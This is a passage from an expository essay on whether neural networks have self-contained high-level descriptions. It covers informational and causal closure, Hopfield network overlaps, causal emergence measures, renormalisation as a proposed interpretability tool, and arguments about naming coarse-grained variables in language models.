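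### Informational and causal closure

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) extends these ideas to systems with memory. Its main example is a computer program. The result of the command c = a + b depends on the values of a and b, but not on the details of the transistors that store them.

Let $X$ be the low-level state of a system and $Z$ the group it belongs to. The high level has informational closure if

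$$I(Z_{\text{past}};\, Z_{\text{future}}) = I(X_{\text{past}};\, Z_{\text{future}}),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure in bits of how much one quantity reveals about another. The right-hand side can't be smaller than the left, because the low-level past determines the high-level past. Informational closure means that it isn't larger either.

To define causal closure, we sort low-level histories into classes, putting two histories together if they give the same probabilities for every high-level future. Only the differences between classes matter to the high level. Causal closure holds if the high-level history is enough to identify the class. Choosing the high-level state then gives as much control over the high-level future as choosing every low-level detail, assuming the low-level description leaves out nothing important. Rosas and colleagues proved that informational and causal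 closure are equivalent.

They also define a weaker property, computational closure, which requires only that merging states in the simplest predictive model of the low level can produce the simplest predictive model of the high level. The weakly lumpable chain has computational closure but lacks informational closure, because seeing A or B improves the prediction.

A simple model of a gas has all three properties. Forty molecules occupy two connected chambers, and at each step one molecule, picked at random, may change sides. The molecules can be arranged in about $10^{12}$ ways, but the number on the left can take only 41 values. If 30 molecules are on the left, the next one picked is on the left with probability 0.75, regardless of which 30 they are. The count is self-contained because the molecules are interchangeable. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) traces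 other familiar high-level quantities to similar symmetries.

A description can be closed without being useful. If we put all states in one group, the high-level state never changes, so its own past predicts it perfectly. A part of the system that consists of independent coin flips is also closed, since no low-level history helps to predict it. Rosas and colleagues detect both cases by constructing the simplest predictive model, which in both cases has only one state.

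### Self-contained descriptions of neural networks

Rosas and colleagues proved closure for the Hopfield network, a classic model of memory. It has $n$ neurons, each with the value 1 or −1, and every neuron receives input from all the others. To store patterns $p^1, \dots, p^m$, one sets the weight between neurons $i$ and $j$ to

$$w_{ij} = \frac1n \sum_{\mu} p_i^\mu p_j^\mu.$$

The overlap $Z^\mu = \frac1n \sum_i p_i^\mu X_i$ measures how closely the network's current state matches pattern $\mu$. The total input to neuron $j$ is then

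$$\sum_i w_{ij} X_i = \sum_\mu p_j^\mu Z^\mu,$$

so the current state affects the next one only through the overlaps. With one stored pattern and ten neurons, eight of which match it, the overlap is $(8-2)/10 = 0.6$. At a typical noise setting, each neuron matches the pattern at the next step with probability $(1 + \tanh 1.2)/2 \approx 0.92$, and it doesn't matter which eight matched before. For 1,000 neurons and five patterns, five numbers do the work of 1,000.

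This closure has a shortcut derivation from the weights that takes one line of algebra. But the weights come from a formula, so the result doesn't show whether trained networks have the same property.

*Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (2021) gives a rule for layered networks that is similar to lumpability, with weights in place of probabilities. Neurons can merge if they have the same bias and activation function and receive the same total weight from each group in the previous layer. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2)$ both equal $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1)$, so one neuron can replace the two. There is no particular reason to expect training to produce exact matches like this.

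One can also ask whether a high-level description of training is self-contained. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*, consider a network whose output $u$ is the product of two weights, $a$ and $w$, and should be 2. Weights of 1 and 1 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 2 and ½. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the output obeys

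$$\frac{du}{dt} = (a^2 + w^2)(2 - u),$$

so it starts rising at a rate of 2 in the first case and 4.25 in the second. The output therefore can't predict its own future. Adding $a^2 + w^2$ as a second high-level variable makes the description self-contained, but it then has two variables, as many as there are weights. The formula given earlier for deep linear networks avoided this problem by starting with equal weights. In that case $a^2 + w^2$ is always $2u$, and the output is enough.

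Wang and colleagues also found a case where grouping greatly reduces the number of variables. They trained a network with 240 ReLU neurons and 720 parameters on three inputs, and grouped the neurons by which of these inputs turned them on. This gave three groups, each described by five averages, such as the average product of a neuron's input and output weights. These 15 averages form a self-contained system, and they reproduced the network's outputs during training with errors of about $10^{-13}$. The equations for the averages hold only until a neuron switches on or off for one of the inputs, so the experiment covered a short stretch of training in which none did.

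The saving also depends on which inputs the description must cover. The 15 numbers give the outputs only for the three training inputs. Wang and colleagues prove that if the neurons all switch on at different points, a smooth description that gives the output for every input needs at least two numbers per neuron. For 240 neurons, that is at least 480 numbers, or two-thirds of the parameter count.

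None of these results covers the features of a language model. To test for closure in a language model, researchers would check whether the features at one layer predict those at the next as well as all the activations do. Rosas and colleagues warn that their theory is hard to apply to data from large systems, mainly because the predictive models can be very large. Researchers would also have to choose the features first, and the result might depend on the dictionary they use.

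### Effective information and causal emergence

In 2013, Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi made the stronger claim that causes can be more informative at a high level than at the low level. They measured this with effective information, which is the mutual information between the state a system is put into and the state that follows, when every starting state is equally likely.

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, gives an example with eight states. Each of the first seven moves to any of those seven with probability 1/7, and the eighth always stays where it is. If we choose the starting state uniformly, all eight next states are equally likely, which is an uncertainty of 3 bits. Knowing the starting state reduces the uncertainty to $\log_2 7$, or 2.81 bits, for the first seven states and to zero for the eighth. The effective information is therefore

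$$3 - \tfrac78 \log_2 7 \approx 0.54 \text{ bits}.$$

Merging the first seven states gives a high level with two states, each of which leads only to itself, so its effective information is 1 bit. Hoel calls the gain of 0.46 bits causal emergence and compares it to an error-correcting code, which makes communication over a noisy channel more reliable.

Critics object to the uniform choice of starting states. The eighth state has probability 1/8 in the low-level calculation but 1/2 in the high-level one. If we give it probability 1/2 at the low level and divide the rest equally among the other seven states, the low level also scores exactly 1 bit and the gain disappears. Merging states can never increase mutual information when the starting probabilities match in this way.

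*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) defends giving equal weight to each state at a given level. Someone testing whether a switch controls a light would not weight "on" and "off" by the number of atoms involved. This is a good reason to design high-level experiments in high-level terms, but equal weighting also means that part of the gain in the original theory can come from changing the experiment.

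The revised theory relies on two quantities, which Hoel argues underlie more than a dozen existing measures of causation. Determinism is high if each state has a predictable effect, and specificity is high if different states have different effects. The score is

$$\text{determinism} + \text{specificity} - 1 = \frac{\text{mutual information}}{\log_2 n},$$

where $n$ is the number of states. In the eight-state example, it rises from 0.18 to 1 after merging. Hoel reports that such gains don't depend on a uniform choice of starting states, and that is true here. With the matching probabilities, the low level scores 1/3 and the high level still scores 1. But both levels carry 1 bit, so the difference comes entirely from dividing by $\log_2 8 = 3$ in one case and $\log_2 2 = 1$ in the other. One could reasonably describe this as more efficient description instead of stronger causation.

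The original theory also picked out a single best level. The revised one follows a path of successive mergers and measures what each level adds. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends this to all possible groupings. In a system of five states, only 5 of the 52 groupings added anything, and the largest contribution came from the intuitive division into a source, a cycle and a pair of end states. The method requires complete knowledge of the transition probabilities, and the number of groupings grows extremely fast, reaching 4,140 for eight states.

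A high-level description can be closed, or self-contained, without showing causal emergence. Suppose each of eight states always leads to itself. Dividing them into two groups of four gives a self-contained description, but the low-level causes are already perfectly reliable and distinct, so the grouping adds nothing by Hoel's measure. Hoel therefore treats closure as a test of whether a description is valid, not whether it has causal power of its own. Predicting a network's behaviour in terms of features requires a self-contained description, whether or not its causes are also stronger.

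An ordinary forward pass has no noise to average away, so any causal emergence has to come from different low-level states that have the same effect. ReLUs create many such cases by turning every negative input into zero. *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel, 2020) calculates effective information for the layers of feedforward networks and tracks it during training. The results describe how the connections between neurons become more sensitive or more redundant, but not whether features have more causal power than neurons.

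### Renormalisation

Exact closure is a demanding condition for a trained network to meet. Physicists often work without it, using a family of methods called renormalisation to identify which details have little effect on large-scale behaviour. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose adapting these methods to neural networks.

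Renormalisation alternates between two operations. Coarse-graining removes fine detail, for example by averaging neighbouring variables. Rescaling then adjusts the units of what remains, so that one can compare the new description with the old one. A long list of independent random numbers with variance 1 makes a simple example. To coarse-grain the list, replace each pair of neighbours with their sum. To rescale it, divide by $\sqrt2$, which brings the variance back to 1. One round multiplies the cumulant of order $r$ by $2^{1-r/2}$:

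| Cumulant | Effect of one round | Effect of ten rounds | Physicists' term |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mean** | × 1.41 | × 32 | Relevant |
| **Variance** | × 1 | × 1 | Marginal |
| **Third** | × 0.71 | ÷ 32 | Irrelevant |
| **Fourth** | × 0.5 | ÷ 1,024 | Irrelevant |

Relevant quantities grow under coarse-graining and irrelevant ones shrink. Lists of numbers may start with very different distributions, but these all come to resemble the bell curve because the cumulants that distinguish them shrink toward zero. Physicists call this universality. Cumulant propagation works well in wide random networks for much the same reason.

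Greenspan and colleagues distinguish two ways renormalisation might apply to networks. In implicit renormalisation, the network itself discards or organises detail. Their clearest example is a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in stages. At high noise levels only the overall composition survives, and textures and edges appear as the noise decreases. Language models similarly track slow-changing facts, such as the topic or the speaker, alongside the grammar of the current phrase. In explicit renormalisation, researchers choose a tool that describes the network at an adjustable resolution. A sparse autoencoder is a rough example, because its features split as the dictionary grows. Greenspan and colleagues want the tool's finest resolution to match the finest detail the network has learned.

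They most hope to establish separation of scales, which would guarantee that, for a chosen behaviour and a coarse description of the network, no change confined to the discarded details can alter the behaviour by more than a stated amount. Researchers could then safely ignore those details. This is much stronger than showing that the details rarely matter, and the difference can be large. In the parameter decomposition of a small language model described earlier, a deliberate search found combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that destroyed the model's output.

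Another danger is that a rare, extreme event can survive many rounds of averaging. Suppose each number in the list of random numbers is 0, except that one in a million is 1,000 or −1,000 with equal probability. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1, as before, but the fourth cumulant starts at about a million and is still nearly 1,000 after ten rounds. About 0.1% of the combined numbers are then around 31 or −31, values a bell curve would practically never produce. This can happen because "irrelevant" describes how a quantity changes from one step to the next, not how large it is. Greenspan and colleagues also warn of "dangerously irrelevant" features, which shrink under coarse-graining but still decisively affect large-scale behaviour.

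### Do networks have a scale?

One objection to applying renormalisation to neural networks is that it needs notions of scale and nearness. Atoms in a magnet have positions and mostly affect their neighbours, so averaging over small regions makes sense. Neurons in a layer have no such arrangement, and any of them can affect any neuron in the next layer.

Greenspan and colleagues accept that networks have no ready-made scale, but reply that nearness can have other meanings, such as the distance between words in a text or the similarity of two inputs as the network represents them. Possible scales include the noise level in a diffusion model, the length of text over which a feature changes, and how much a pattern contributes to variation in the activations. They expect the right scale to be a combination of these, which researchers would have to discover and justify by experiment. In physics,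 different ways of coarse-graining often lead to the same large-scale theory, so the choice may not have to be perfect. But they concede that a badly chosen scale could produce a description in which everything affects everything else.

This answer turns the objection into a research problem but doesn't solve it. It shows that networks have several candidate scales, but not that details at one scale have only limited effects at another. How to rescale a network is also unsettled. In physics, units of measurement help determine this, but the numbers in a network have no units, and Greenspan and colleagues say that the principles that would replace units are unknown.

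Renormalisation has already produced some results for idealised networks. *Wilsonian renormalisation of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* treats learning in very wide networks as a form of regression. Its method removes patterns that are too weak to learn from the available data and raises the assumed noise level to compensate. The method predicted how the error falls with more data on several real datasets. In 2024, Antonio Sclocchi and colleagues used artificial data with a tree-like structure to study diffusion models that add noise to an image and then remove it. They predicted that beyond a critical amount of noise, the chance of getting back the same kind of object drops sharply, and they confirmed this with real images.

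The application to interpretability is still a proposal. Greenspan and colleagues call for a toy model showing how features combine across scales, and for a general tool for extracting such features from real networks. They don't claim that neural networks are renormalisable in the strict physical sense. They expect separation of scales to hold first in toy models and acknowledge that any guarantees may weaken in realistic ones. The proposal can still be tested, because the scheme is wrong if disturbing the supposedly irrelevant details changes the chosen behaviour too much.

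### Naming the variables

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argue that anyone who claims emergence in a language model must identify the coarse-grained variables responsible. These variables must explain or predict the behaviour at their own level, without reference to individual weights and activations. Fluid dynamics meets this standard because it predicts flows from bulk quantities such as pressure without tracking individual molecules. A sudden improvement on a benchmark is insufficient because it doesn't show how the network's internal organisation changed.

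They consider this especially important for trained systems. The molecules of a fluid are simple and nearly identical, so any complex pattern must come from their interactions. Training adjusts every parameter of a network individually, so its complex behaviour might instead come piece by piece from the data, and the network might have no simpler description.

The networks that learned modular addition come closest to having a self-contained high-level description. Their high-level variables are the sines and cosines of a few angles, and a short formula converts these into a score for each possible answer.

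Krakauer and colleagues think the board in Othello-GPT may qualify, but they call the evidence that it causes the model's predictions weak. This seems too harsh, since edits to the board changed the predicted moves almost exactly as the rules of Othello require. Their doubts about how compact the model's internal mechanism is are better founded, because it may be a large collection of local rules. The board is also not self-contained from layer to layer. Later layers can undo an edit made at only one layer, so other activations must also help determine the later board.

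Belief states in small transformers have a clearer law, Bayes' rule, which gives the next belief from the current one and the next token without any other detail of the earlier text. However, this law comes from the process that generates the text, and the networks follow it only approximately and by different steps.

Most features of large language models fall further short of a self-contained description. A direction for sycophancy is a variable that helps predict how further training will affect the model, but nobody has a law for how it combines with other variables to produce an answer. A sparse autoencoder yields thousands of variables, which change with the size of the dictionary and the random starting point. Even a well-named feature such as "in French" would satisfy Krakauer and colleagues only as part of a theory that predicts what the model does with it.

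A feature could meet their requirement without being weakly emergent. Their own examples of emergence include memories that a network can recall from partial cues, as a Hopfield network does. The overlaps between a Hopfield network's state and its stored memories are a few variables whose current values predict their later values without reference to individual neurons, and the law they follow can be derived from the weights in one line.
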